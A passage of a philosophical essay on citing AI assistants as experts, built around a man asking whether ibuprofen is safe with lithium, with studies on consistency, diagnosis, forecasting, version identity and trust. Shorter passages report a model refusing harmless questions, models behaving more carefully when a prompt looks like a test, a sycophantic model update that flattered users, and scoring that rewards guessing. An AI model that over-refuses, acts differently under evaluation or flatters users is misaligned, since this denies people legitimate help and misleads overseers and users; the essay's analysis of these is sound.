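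The researchers had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so their results don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The results do show that human experience is a poor guide to where models will fail. For example, a model may have more trouble reading a photographed label than answering a question about pharmacology. If the man had photographed the label on his tablets instead of typing "lithium", his friend would have assumed that the model could read it, because every pharmacist can.

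Some models are also much more uneven than others. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen reliably solved 93 per cent of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions but only 48 per cent of the visual ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, scored between 89 and 98 per cent in each of the four broad categories. So a proponent may have a good answer to the worry about unevenness, but only if he can say which model he is citing instead of just "the AI".

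A human expert can also show where her field ends by saying that she is unsure. Kelly and colleagues used another model to check wrong answers for such signs of doubt. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39 per cent of their wrong answers, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4 per cent of wrong responses. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether a model's doubt is a sign of error or just a habit of speech. Either way, an assistant usually won't tell a listener that it has left its field.

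### Right once and right every time

The study was designed mainly to measure consistency. Each of its 136 final questions had four versions with the same logic but different names, wording or layout, and every model answered each of the 544 resulting prompts six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a single answer is right, and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a question's four versions four times.

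The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell least, from 97.8 to 92.4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by only 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a source that is right 98 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets 16 answers in a row right only 72 per cent of the time. The best models do better than this because their errors cluster on particular prompts. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

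These results don't show that people are more consistent, because the human volunteers answered only the original version of each question, and answered it once rather than 16 times. They were right 90.8 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had thrown out the questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. On a single try, the best models did better than a typical person.

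The small size of the gaps matters more for the field question. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four versions caused any trouble, usually only one version did. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models gave wrong answers to the same version. That version drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together drew 11. If a model can fail on one wording of a question but not on others, a list of topics can't describe its field. The friend could accept that the assistant is good at drug interactions and still doubt its answer to this question.

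One type of error resembles the headache case. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that changed it, or had accepted a false premise. "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" is a familiar question, and for most people the answer is yes, but taking lithium changes that. Warnings about this pair of drugs are common enough that a strong assistant would probably catch the problem, but the same mistake is easier to imagine with a drug that few people take.

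### A medical score and a question about drugs

The man might reply that AI has beaten doctors. He is probably thinking of the result in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an October announcement that accompanied a paper in *Science*. It is about MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing patients.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the method in an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the participant asks for, and invents plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and counts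 it as right if the treatment would be largely the same. MAI-DxO is a single language model playing a panel of five doctors. One of them keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of the hard cases in the new study. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

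In 2025 Nori and colleagues did not know whether success on rare, instructive cases would carry over to everyday ones. The emergency cases matter to the field question because the new result suggests that much of it does. The comparison with doctors is less impressive because the physicians worked alone and Microsoft did not include specialist teams. In practice, a generalist would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist. The study also measured only diagnosis, not the quality of treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

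The system's diagnosis score does not establish how reliable it is on drug interactions. If a doctor scored 83 per cent on these cases, the score would show that she was unusually good at her job, and we would happily ask her about lithium too, because we know that she studied pharmacology at medical school and had to pass it. A model has not gone through a curriculum like that. It has taken in a lot of text about drugs, and some of the cases depend on what a substance does to the body, so a high score is some evidence of skill with drugs. But nobody in the study asked the system whether a patient could safely add one tablet to another, so its score gives no error rate for that.

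The man was also not using MAI-DxO, and the record belongs to that whole system, not just to the model inside it. In one of the 2025 cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning and got the diagnosis wrong, while the panel built on the same model asked about hand sanitiser early and got it right. The difference may be modest with a strong model, since o3 alone scored 78.6 per cent in 2025 and the standard panel 81.9. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), likewise reports that, according to the new study's data, much of the improvement came from better underlying models. That helps the man a little if his assistant runs on one of them.

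### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A test score predicts performance on new questions only if the test questions were new to the model. If the questions and their answers were in its training text, the model may have memorized the answers without learning how to work them out. This is hard to rule out when the training text includes a large part of the internet.

The diagnosis cases had been in print for up to eight years, so Nori and colleagues barred the doctors in the 2025 study from searching online, where they might have found the published answers. To check whether the models had memorized the answers, they set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which had appeared after the models' training ended. The AI systems did about as well on these as on the older ones, and often slightly better, so memorization does not seem to explain their scores. The same cases may not work as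 a check on a model trained a year later, because its training data may include them. Kelly and colleagues protect their test by publishing only 112 of the 544 prompts.

Leaks can also be partial. FutureSearch, a company that tests how well models forecast, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's search queries for signs that the model already had information about how the events in its test turned out, and found none. But Opus 5's training ended closer to the dates in question than its rivals' did, and the company could not rule out that this gave the model more information about the news of the period and let it search more precisely.

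If a leaked test included the man's question about lithium and ibuprofen and the assistant memorised the right answer, it will probably give him that answer. The leak only weakens the inference from the assistant's score on that test to how well it answers questions that were not on it.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A language model could show a similar difference without anybody intending it. Developers train models partly on questions with checkable answers, which tend to look like exam questions, and a model may produce more careful work when a prompt looks like one. Some models' written working has included remarks that a prompt seems to be a test. If a model is more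 careful in a test than in a chat, its score is an upper limit on how well it will perform for users. The best precaution is to test it on questions that real users have typed, with nothing to mark them as a test.

The man's question would differ from a test question in any case, because an examiner usually supplies the relevant facts, while a man asking about a headache may not think to mention his kidney problems.

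### Claims that events have settled

The answer to a forecasting question can't leak beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet. Metaculus, a platform where people estimate the probability of future events, has used such questions to compare AI systems with its best human forecasters. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professionals and many bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. After the events, it scored both teams. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professionals, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher.

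Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap shrank to 0.26 points in the next contest. It had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. But as Metaculus observed after the spring contest, a difference too small to detect is not the same as a tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot over the summer.

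This is a strong record by the standards of expert forecasting. The experts in Tetlock's study barely beat chance, and Metaculus's professionals are much harder to beat. But the record is that of particular bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer contest into one team, the team finished 12 points behind the professionals. The spring winner combined several search services and models, and none of the simpler bots that Metaculus ran with a single standard prompt reached the top ten.

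Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits what can be concluded from the bots' record. The objection is fair, because a bot that does well on questions about the next quarter may do badly on questions about the next decade. But Good Judgment's remark that the professionals have won every Metaculus contest by a large margin no longer holds after the spring and summer of 2026. Good Judgment also has a stake in the matter, since it sells the forecasts of its own human "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best models about level with superforecasters.

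Someone who cites one of the top bots on whether a company will go public by March therefore has a good answer to the field question. The man with the headache can't use that answer, and his own experience is a much worse record than he thinks. Metaculus finds out whether each forecast was right, whereas he has rarely found out whether the assistant was. When he says it has always been right about his tablets, he probably means that he followed its advice and nothing bad happened. But a wrong answer about drugs often does no noticeable harm, and when it does, the patient may blame something else.

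### How much a short record supports

Suppose he was more careful than that, and checked 20 of the assistant's earlier answers about drugs with a pharmacist, who found them all correct. If the assistant's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)²⁰. An assistant that gets 14 per cent of its answers wrong, or about one in seven, would still produce a perfect record about 5 per cent of the time. The record therefore excludes error rates above about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones.

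Longer records exclude more. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of correct answers.

| Correct answers, with no errors | Highest error rate the record leaves open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures are limits, not estimates. If the man began by thinking every error rate equally likely, then after 20 correct answers he should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 22. That risk would be fine for a film recommendation but far too high for a drug that can poison him.

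The calculation also assumes that the next question is drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones, so the field question affects the numbers too. A record might consist of 299 correct answers about drug interactions, five of which concern lithium. If his friend counts all 299, the error rate is at most about 1 per cent, but if she counts only the five about lithium, it could be as high as 45 per cent. The right figure depends on whether skill with other drugs carries over to lithium. We would count all 299 for a pharmacist without much thought, because she learned the subject as a whole. For a model, somebody has to check, for instance by testing whether it does equally well across different classes of drug.

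### When the version changes

Companies replace their models every few months, often under nearly the same name, and the man's 20 answers may have come from a version he no longer uses. Whether or not the new version counts as the same model, it can perform differently, so the old track record may not apply to it. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.1 reliably solved 50 per cent of the question groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 reliably solved 74 per cent. A newer version is not always better. In the spring contest, Metaculus gave a range of models the same prompt, and the bot built on GPT-5.1 scored above the one built on GPT-5.2, though the margins of error overlap.

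A model's settings can matter as much as its version. When Kelly and colleagues limited how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 generated before answering, its consistency score fell from 68 to 35 per cent. Someone who quotes a score from the highest setting while using an app on a lower one is, for practical purposes, quoting a different source's record.

A new version therefore has no track record unless someone shows that it resembles the old one. A fairly easy way to do this is to ask both versions the same questions and compare their answers. Suppose the old version is wrong on at most 1 per cent of drug questions, and the new one agrees with it on all of 299 questions picked at random. Then the two probably differ on at most 1 per cent of such questions, so the new version is probably wrong on at most about 2 per cent. The comparison can be run without knowing the right answers, and a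 pharmacist need only check the answers where the versions disagree.

### Testing a model on thousands of cases

Defenders of AI systems can reasonably reply that a model can take far more tests than any human expert ever will. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model. The physicians in the 2025 diagnosis study completed 36 cases each on average, and a doctor who gets 15 of 36 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 58 per cent. Few patients have even that much information about their own doctor. Every copy of a given model version also has the same numerical settings, so one round of testing can serve everyone who uses that version the way the testers did.

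We trust the pharmacist on a smaller sample because she resembles generations of pharmacists who passed similar examinations and went on to give mostly sound advice, so their record also counts in her favour. A model has no such profession behind it. Its defenders are right that direct testing can make up for this, and for a narrow question like the man's it could be better evidence than a licence. But this shows only that a model can have a track record. The proponent still has to produce one for the field in dispute, and thousands of diagnoses or forecasts are no substitute for it.

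Such a test would not be hard to design for drug interactions. Testers could take several hundred pairs of drugs from an official list, add pairs known to be safe, and phrase the questions as patients do. They would ask each question several times in different words and keep the questions private. They would need the safe pairs because an assistant that warned against every combination would never miss a dangerous one but still be useless. The 2025 diagnosis study could not measure false alarms because all of its simulated patients were seriously ill. The man's friend would want the two error rates separately, because a needless warning leaves him with a headache, while a false all-clear could put him in hospital.

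## The opinion question and a source without a stable identity

Walton's opinion question, "What did E assert that implies A?", requires the proponent to name a speaker and produce a statement. Both are usually easy with a human expert. A patient can give her surgeon's name, and anybody who doubts her can ring him and ask what he said. Walton counts failing to name the expert among the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise, especially in politics and news magazines, where "experts say" something and nobody can trace them to an institution. One of his original 1989 questions was whether the proponent had interpreted the expert correctly.

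"The assistant says I can take ibuprofen with my lithium tablets" is not much better than "experts say". The man's friend doesn't know which assistant he means, which version of it he used or what he typed. She could open the same app and ask the same question, but she might reach a different model, and even the same model might give her a different answer.

### Which thing is the speaker

At least five things could be E. It could be the model's weights, which are the numerical settings that training produced, or a dated version, which is a release the company identifies by name and date. It could be the product, which adds the company's hidden instructions before whatever the user types. It could also be the persona, the character with a name and a manner that seems to be answering, or the single conversation.

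An AI system's behaviour can change within a few days while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began updating GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected a subtle change and did not announce it. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

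Someone who asked GPT-4o the same question on Wednesday, on Saturday and early on Monday therefore got answers from three different combinations of weights and instructions, all with the same name. While the update was rolling out, two people could have got different versions at the same moment. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year.

The table shows how each candidate applies to a silent update like this one, a retired model, and two products that use the same model.

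| Candidate for E | Silent update | Retired model | Two products, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new source, though users see no sign of it | Outsiders can't question it, unless the weights are public | One source, even if the products answer differently |
| Dated version | A new source, if the company gives it a new date | The citation still picks out one source, but a listener may be unable to question it | One source |
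| Product with its instructions | Same name, different behaviour | The product carries on with another model inside | Two sources |
| Persona | Same name, perhaps a changed character | May carry over to the next model | One or two, depending on the instructions |
| Single conversation | May change source halfway through | Only the transcript remains | Two sources, but so are any two conversations |

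The weights alone are not enough to identify the source, because OpenAI's Sunday repair changed the answers without changing the weights. Suppose a pharmacy chain and a games company license the same model, and the pharmacy's hidden instructions require it to check every drug question against an official list. The two products could easily disagree about lithium, and a good record for the pharmacy's product would not carry over to the games company's. The product's name is not enough either, since it stayed the same all week while the answers changed.

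Philosophers have recently taken up a related question, mostly to work out what would have the mind if a language model had one. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs, meaning that it behaves as if it believed things, whether or not it does. He identifies this agent with a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread.

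*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A model is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs to fit it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a single conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, each handling many other conversations.

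A speaker that exists only in one conversation would make a poor expert to cite, because it began when the man typed his question and has no track record. A model is worth testing because it stays the same, though Chalmers counts that against it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers dwells on the mechanics and passes over the more interesting problems. But the mechanics are the part that helps somebody check a citation.

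For example, some products switch between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, sometimes within one conversation. Chalmers treats the whole thread as one interlocutor, while Beckmann and Butlin would count a separate one for each model. Their count suits the friend better, because she can learn little about the fast model's answer from the slow model's record.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any speaker persists through even one conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more carries over, because the model stores lists of numbers for each piece of text it processes and uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, which is small compared with leading models, the 101st step draws on 64,000 links to earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers.

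But a computer can recalculate all these numbers from the text and the weights. This simplifies citation, because the version and the full text determine the probabilities from which the software draws the answer. The full text here includes the instructions and search results that users often don't see.

Beckmann and Butlin also defend two views in which the individual is partly a persona. But a persona is hard to cite because companies deliberately adjust it. OpenAI describes its five GPT-4o updates as changes to "personality and helpfulness".

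The best candidate for E is therefore a dated version of the system running with particular instructions and settings, since that is what can have a track record. The conversation is where E made the statement. Similarly, when we cite a pharmacist's letter, we name her as the expert and use the date to identify the letter in which she made the statement.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose the man opens ten new conversations and asks the same question in each. In seven, the assistant answers that ibuprofen is safe with lithium (claim A), and in three, that it is not. A strong current assistant would probably do better on such a well-known pair of drugs, but its answers might split like this on a rarer pair. He could cite a single answer, the majority answer, or the proportion of answers that support A.

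Someone who cites a single answer from an AI system is reporting one random draw. If the system gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and the opposite answer 30 per cent of the time, two people who each ask once will get opposite answers 42 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a particular answer can also keep asking. The less common answer will appear at least once in five tries with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and a listener who hears only that answer can't tell how many tries it took.

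The majority answer is steadier, but ten tries don't establish it very firmly. A model equally likely to give either answer would produce a split of 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. If 70 of a hundred tries gave A, the long-run share of A answers would be between about 60 and 79 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

By asking more times, the man learns which answer the model tends to give, which may not be the true one. If a model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority of eleven tries will be right 92 per cent of the time, but if it gives the right answer only 30 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong 92 per cent of the time. The man is in the second situation, so repeating the question would make him more confident of a dangerous mistake. Repetition doesn't help at all with the prompts that Kelly and colleagues' models got wrong on every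 try.

It would be reasonable to read the proportion as a degree of confidence, and say that the assistant is 70 per cent sure, if somebody had looked at many questions with a 7 to 3 split and found the majority answer right about 70 per cent of the time. Without such a check the figure may mean very little, partly because it depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the differences between probabilities before each draw. Suppose the answer depends on one draw with a 70 per cent chance of "yes". Halving the temperature from its standard value raises that chance to 84 per cent, and doubling it lowers the chance to 60, without changing what the model has learned about lithium.

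The man does best to report the count without stating a level of confidence. If a pharmacist had said yes seven times and no three times, people would say that she didn't know, not that she had told him it was safe. So a split like this doesn't support the premise that E asserts A, and three warnings of poisoning are reason enough to read the leaflet. If all ten answers agreed, he could fairly say that the assistant's answer was A, though the true rate of contrary answers could still be as high as 26 per cent.

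The man would learn more by rewording his question than by repeating it. Asking the one bad version of Kelly and colleagues' spatial questions ten times would have given a misleading picture of how the models handled the problem. He should try both "Is ibuprofen safe with lithium?" and "Ibuprofen's fine with lithium, right?" to see whether the wording affects the answer.

He may also have misreported the answer, which is the error Walton's 1989 question was meant to catch. Perhaps the assistant wrote that ibuprofen is generally safe for an occasional headache, and that anyone taking other medicines should ask a pharmacist. That answer doesn't imply A. People easily drop the second half of such an answer when they pass it on.

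### One question on three computers

A New York judge ran a small version of this experiment in *Matter of Weber* (2024). Owen Weber complained to the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and estates, that his aunt, as trustee, had kept a house in the Bahamas when she should have sold it and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have grown to in an index fund and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that runs on a language model.

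When he testified, Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name its sources, or explain how it arrives at an answer. No testimony established whether its figures accounted for fund fees or taxes. The court therefore knew that Copilot had supported the expert, but not what he had asked it or what its answer covered.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would be worth at the end of January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on another, and a little more than $951,000 on a third. The court acknowledged that the differences were not large, but held that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

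This puts too much weight on the variation. The three figures are within about 0.3 per cent of each other, which would hardly matter in an estimate of damages. Their closeness doesn't show that they are right, since all three could contain the same mistake. The first figure implies growth of about 8.6 per cent a year, which anybody can compare with the fund's published returns. The lost prompt seems to me the more serious failure, because without it the other side could not ask Copilot the same question or see what Ranson had left out.

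Ranson's use of Copilot did not decide the case. The court had already rejected his figures for other reasons, including that he started his calculation more than three years too early.

The court's own experiment is also hard to repeat because the opinion quotes the judge's question but doesn't give the version of Copilot or the date of the test. The judge then asked Copilot whether it was reliable, and it replied "You bet" and advised checking with experts on critical issues. The Saratoga County Surrogate's Court took such replies as clear evidence that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision, which is surprising because the court had just found Copilot's answers too variable to trust.

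### Whether a machine asserts anything

Even when the exact text and the AI system's version are known, the text may not count as an assertion. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) say the standard view in epistemology is that only people can testify. They quote Stephen Wright, who gives as one reason that speakers know things and instruments don't. Elizabeth Fricker adds that nobody thinks a fuel gauge testifies to how much fuel is left, or that tree rings testify to a tree's age.

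Ernest Sosa takes the opposite view and treats human testimony as a kind of instrument, which gives us knowledge when it reliably indicates the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say too many false things for testimony in general to be reliable.

Fricker discusses an awkward case for the standard view, an automated airport announcement. A traveller who discovers that a machine produced the words has no less reason to believe the departure time, because the announcement still relays what is known. Likewise, an assistant that finds the official leaflet on lithium and repeats the warning relays what pharmacologists know, and the man can cite the leaflet. But if it generates the answer from its weights alone, there may be nobody who knows that answer and has passed it on.

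Freiman and Miller propose the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that works like testimony under some conditions, even though the machine is not a person. They list four ways in which it differs from the human kind:

- It is not imaginative or playful.
- It follows a script and stays within the contexts for which somebody programmed it.
- It goes wrong differently, since a small error in the input can cause a big one in the output.
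- It does not come from a being with moral worth.

The first two no longer hold up well, since a current assistant can write a comic poem about lithium and then explain its chemistry. The third holds up much better, as the spatial questions show.

Freiman has since proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, for what people come to believe from conversational AI. We form instrument-based beliefs by reading signs, such as a needle on a dial, and testimony-based beliefs by believing what a person tells us. A chatbot gives us sentences, as a person would, but no person is speaking. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the exchange as make-believe, in which users pretend that somebody is speaking, but thinks they can still gain knowledge from it through quasi-testimony.

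Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that a language model can't plausibly have the right ones. They reject the assumption that a model defers to other people for the meaning of its words, the way somebody who says "arthritis" without knowing exactly what it is relies on doctors to fix the meaning. So they don't accept the natural reply that a model's words borrow their meaning from ours. If they are right, the premise "E asserts that A" is false of every language model, and no appeal to one can fit Walton's scheme as he wrote it.

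The scheme can still work if the proponent uses a weaker premise, that this version of the model, in reply to this question, produced a text which an ordinary reader would take to state A. Readers of English know what "Ibuprofen is safe with lithium" would mean if a pharmacist wrote it, and testers can measure how often a model's sentences are true when read that way. That is enough to connect the track record to the claim, although the weaker premise leaves out the responsibility that a person takes on by asserting something.

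### Who signs a proof

Mathematicians have had to decide in practice who is speaking, because a paper needs a name at the top. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had been only 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

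Mathematicians, AI companies and publishers have not agreed on whom to credit for work produced with AI. According to Quanta, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Authorship in the AI Age* that most publishers bar AI tools from authorship on the ground that they can't take responsibility for the work.

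The paper Fortnow was writing about, which settled Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, names only "OpenAI" as its author. He compares it to the "ATLAS Collaboration" paper on the Higgs boson, which lists nearly three thousand people at the end, and thinks OpenAI should list its people too if it publishes. He argues that a model becomes a tool once a company has released it, so an outsider who proves something with it should disclose its role but need not make the company a co-author.

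Neither corporate signature answers the opinion question well. "OpenAI" identifies somebody who can reply to a letter, but the proof came from an internal model that outsiders could not question. "Claude" is the name of a whole series of models. Mathematicians can accept this because they can check the proof, whereas the man's friend can't check the pharmacology. But even mathematicians need a statement to examine. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies to a survey about an OpenAI announcement that claimed many results but gave no details.

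In one of Fortnow's thought experiments, a professor writes a paper with a student by email, then learns that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but he would find it strange to publish it under the professor's name alone. Citing the student is worse than citing Walton's unnamed expert, because readers with questions would go to someone who can't answer them.

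Disclosure statements are more useful to a reader who wants to check. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed ones, and he opens with his own. It names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tasks he gave it, such as searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that humans did all the writing. CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for the typesetting system most mathematicians use, lets authors attach a disclosure to a particular lemma or theorem, so readers can see which claims depended on AI.

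### A citation that somebody can check

A citation of an AI answer that a listener can check has to contain the following:

- The product, the exact model version and the date, with settings such as the level of reasoning and whether web search was on.
- Everything the user typed, including earlier messages, and anything the product had stored about the user.
- The complete answer, with its qualifications and any pages it drew on.
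- The number of times the proponent asked, the different wordings, and how the answers divided.

A film recommendation doesn't need all this detail. The man asking about lithium could provide it in a few minutes, most of them spent asking the question again. He might write that he asked a named version in its phone app on 3 December, with search off, whether he could take ibuprofen with lithium. He could then report that he got a yes in seven of ten fresh conversations and a no in the other three, and attach all ten.

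He can't supply the hidden instructions, and his app may not show the exact version. The date partly makes up for this if the company publishes a record of its changes. After the trouble in April 2025, OpenAI promised to do this even for subtle changes. Once the company retires the model, the friend can still read its answer but can no longer ask it questions herself.

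## The trustworthiness question and a source with no reputation to lose

Suppose the man supplies all of this and also shows his friend that this version of the assistant correctly answered several hundred test questions about drug interactions. She can still ask Walton's question about trustworthiness, "Is E personally reliable as a source?", because a source that can give the right answer may not give it. If he typed "Ibuprofen's fine with lithium, right?", the assistant may have agreed with him, even though it would have warned anyone who asked neutrally.

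Walton's sub-questions on bias, honesty and conscientiousness cover the ways a knowledgeable person can still be untrustworthy. A pharmacist may recommend a painkiller because its maker pays her, tell a customer something she doesn't believe, or not bother to look up a drug interaction. An examination in pharmacology would not reveal these faults, because none of them is a lack of knowledge.

### What trust in an expert requires

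The philosopher John Hardwig did much to make this kind of trust a topic in the theory of knowledge. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the fact that he believes many things without having the evidence himself. In 1991 he proposed the principle that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, Hardwig thinks that A's reasons should concern B's character, and that B should be honest, competent in the field, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge.

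Of the qualities Hardwig lists, competence falls under Walton's expertise question, and honesty and conscientiousness fall under his trustworthiness question. Walton has no separate question about whether experts can judge their own limits, though a listener depends on that ability whenever an expert says she is sure. Hardwig's list leaves out bias, which can mislead an honest and careful expert without her noticing.

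On a rival account, A needs to know only that B would lose by misleading her, and nothing about B's character. Bruner (2013), in *Policing Epistemic Communities*, supports this with a simple game-theoretic model in which scientists can investigate their colleagues' findings as well as do their own research. The ability to investigate is often enough to keep honesty high. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, argues that self-interest is too narrow a basis for trust. In a later paper that Rolin discusses, she adds that the account assumes somebody always detects misconduct and punishes it effectively. But peer reviewers don't audit every step of an experiment, and universities and journals can discipline people only locally. Hardwig answers that no institutions are "people-proof", so listeners can't avoid relying on character.

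Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, suggests a more cautious attitude. Trusting a colleague means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, while *relying* on her means assuming only that she can and does try to have them, perhaps out of self-interest. A lost hiker, for example, may follow directions from a stranger who isn't sure of them, then ask again when she meets someone else. Machery quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a young researcher's original data after his exciting first results, and later found that he had made up data. Machery advises her to keep relying on colleagues, but on the basis of real signs of competence and good intentions.

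This would be a sensible way to treat a chatbot, except that it still assumes the source is trying to get things right.

### Why an expert's willingness to speak is evidence

An expert with a reputation gives her listeners some evidence just by being willing to answer. Suppose a pharmacist gains one unit of goodwill for each correct answer and loses 50 for each error, and every error comes to light. She benefits from answering only when she thinks her chance of being wrong is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Otherwise she is better off saying that she would have to check. So a customer who knows what she stands to lose can infer from her answer that she is fairly sure of it.

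The inference weakens quickly if errors stay hidden. Suppose the pharmacist gains *g* by answering unless an error comes to light, in which case she loses *L*. If errors come to light with probability *d*, she gains on average by answering when her chance of being wrong is below *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)). If one error in ten comes to light, that limit rises from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, she gains on average even when she is certain that she is wrong. Many wrong answers about drugs do no noticeable harm, so the rate of discovery may be low. Most pharmacists behave better than they would if they followed only this calculation, which suggests that Hardwig is right about character.

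A language model has no customers, licence or career to lose. Nothing happens to it if the man goes to hospital, and usually nobody will tell it that he did. We therefore can't treat the fact that it answered as evidence on the grounds that it fears being wrong.

Training could supply something similar. If developers gave a model one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus 50 for a wrong answer, a model that learned to maximise its score would answer under the same conditions as the pharmacist. Graders would also catch every error on questions whose answers they knew, whereas a pharmacist's customers miss some errors. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most of the tests developers use give no more credit for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer. A model does best on such tests by guessing when it doesn't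 know the answer.

A user usually can't find out how the developer scored the answers. Even if they could, a scoring rule works like this only for questions whose answers someone can grade.

### Indifference to truth

Mizrahi has two arguments against treating language models as epistemic authorities. The first can be set out like this:

1. If language models are bullshit machines, they should not have the status of epistemic authorities worthy of our respect.
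2. Language models are bullshit machines.
3. So they should not have that status.

"Bullshit" is a technical term here, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar believes that what he says is false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies the term to ChatGPT on the ground that it cannot care about anything.

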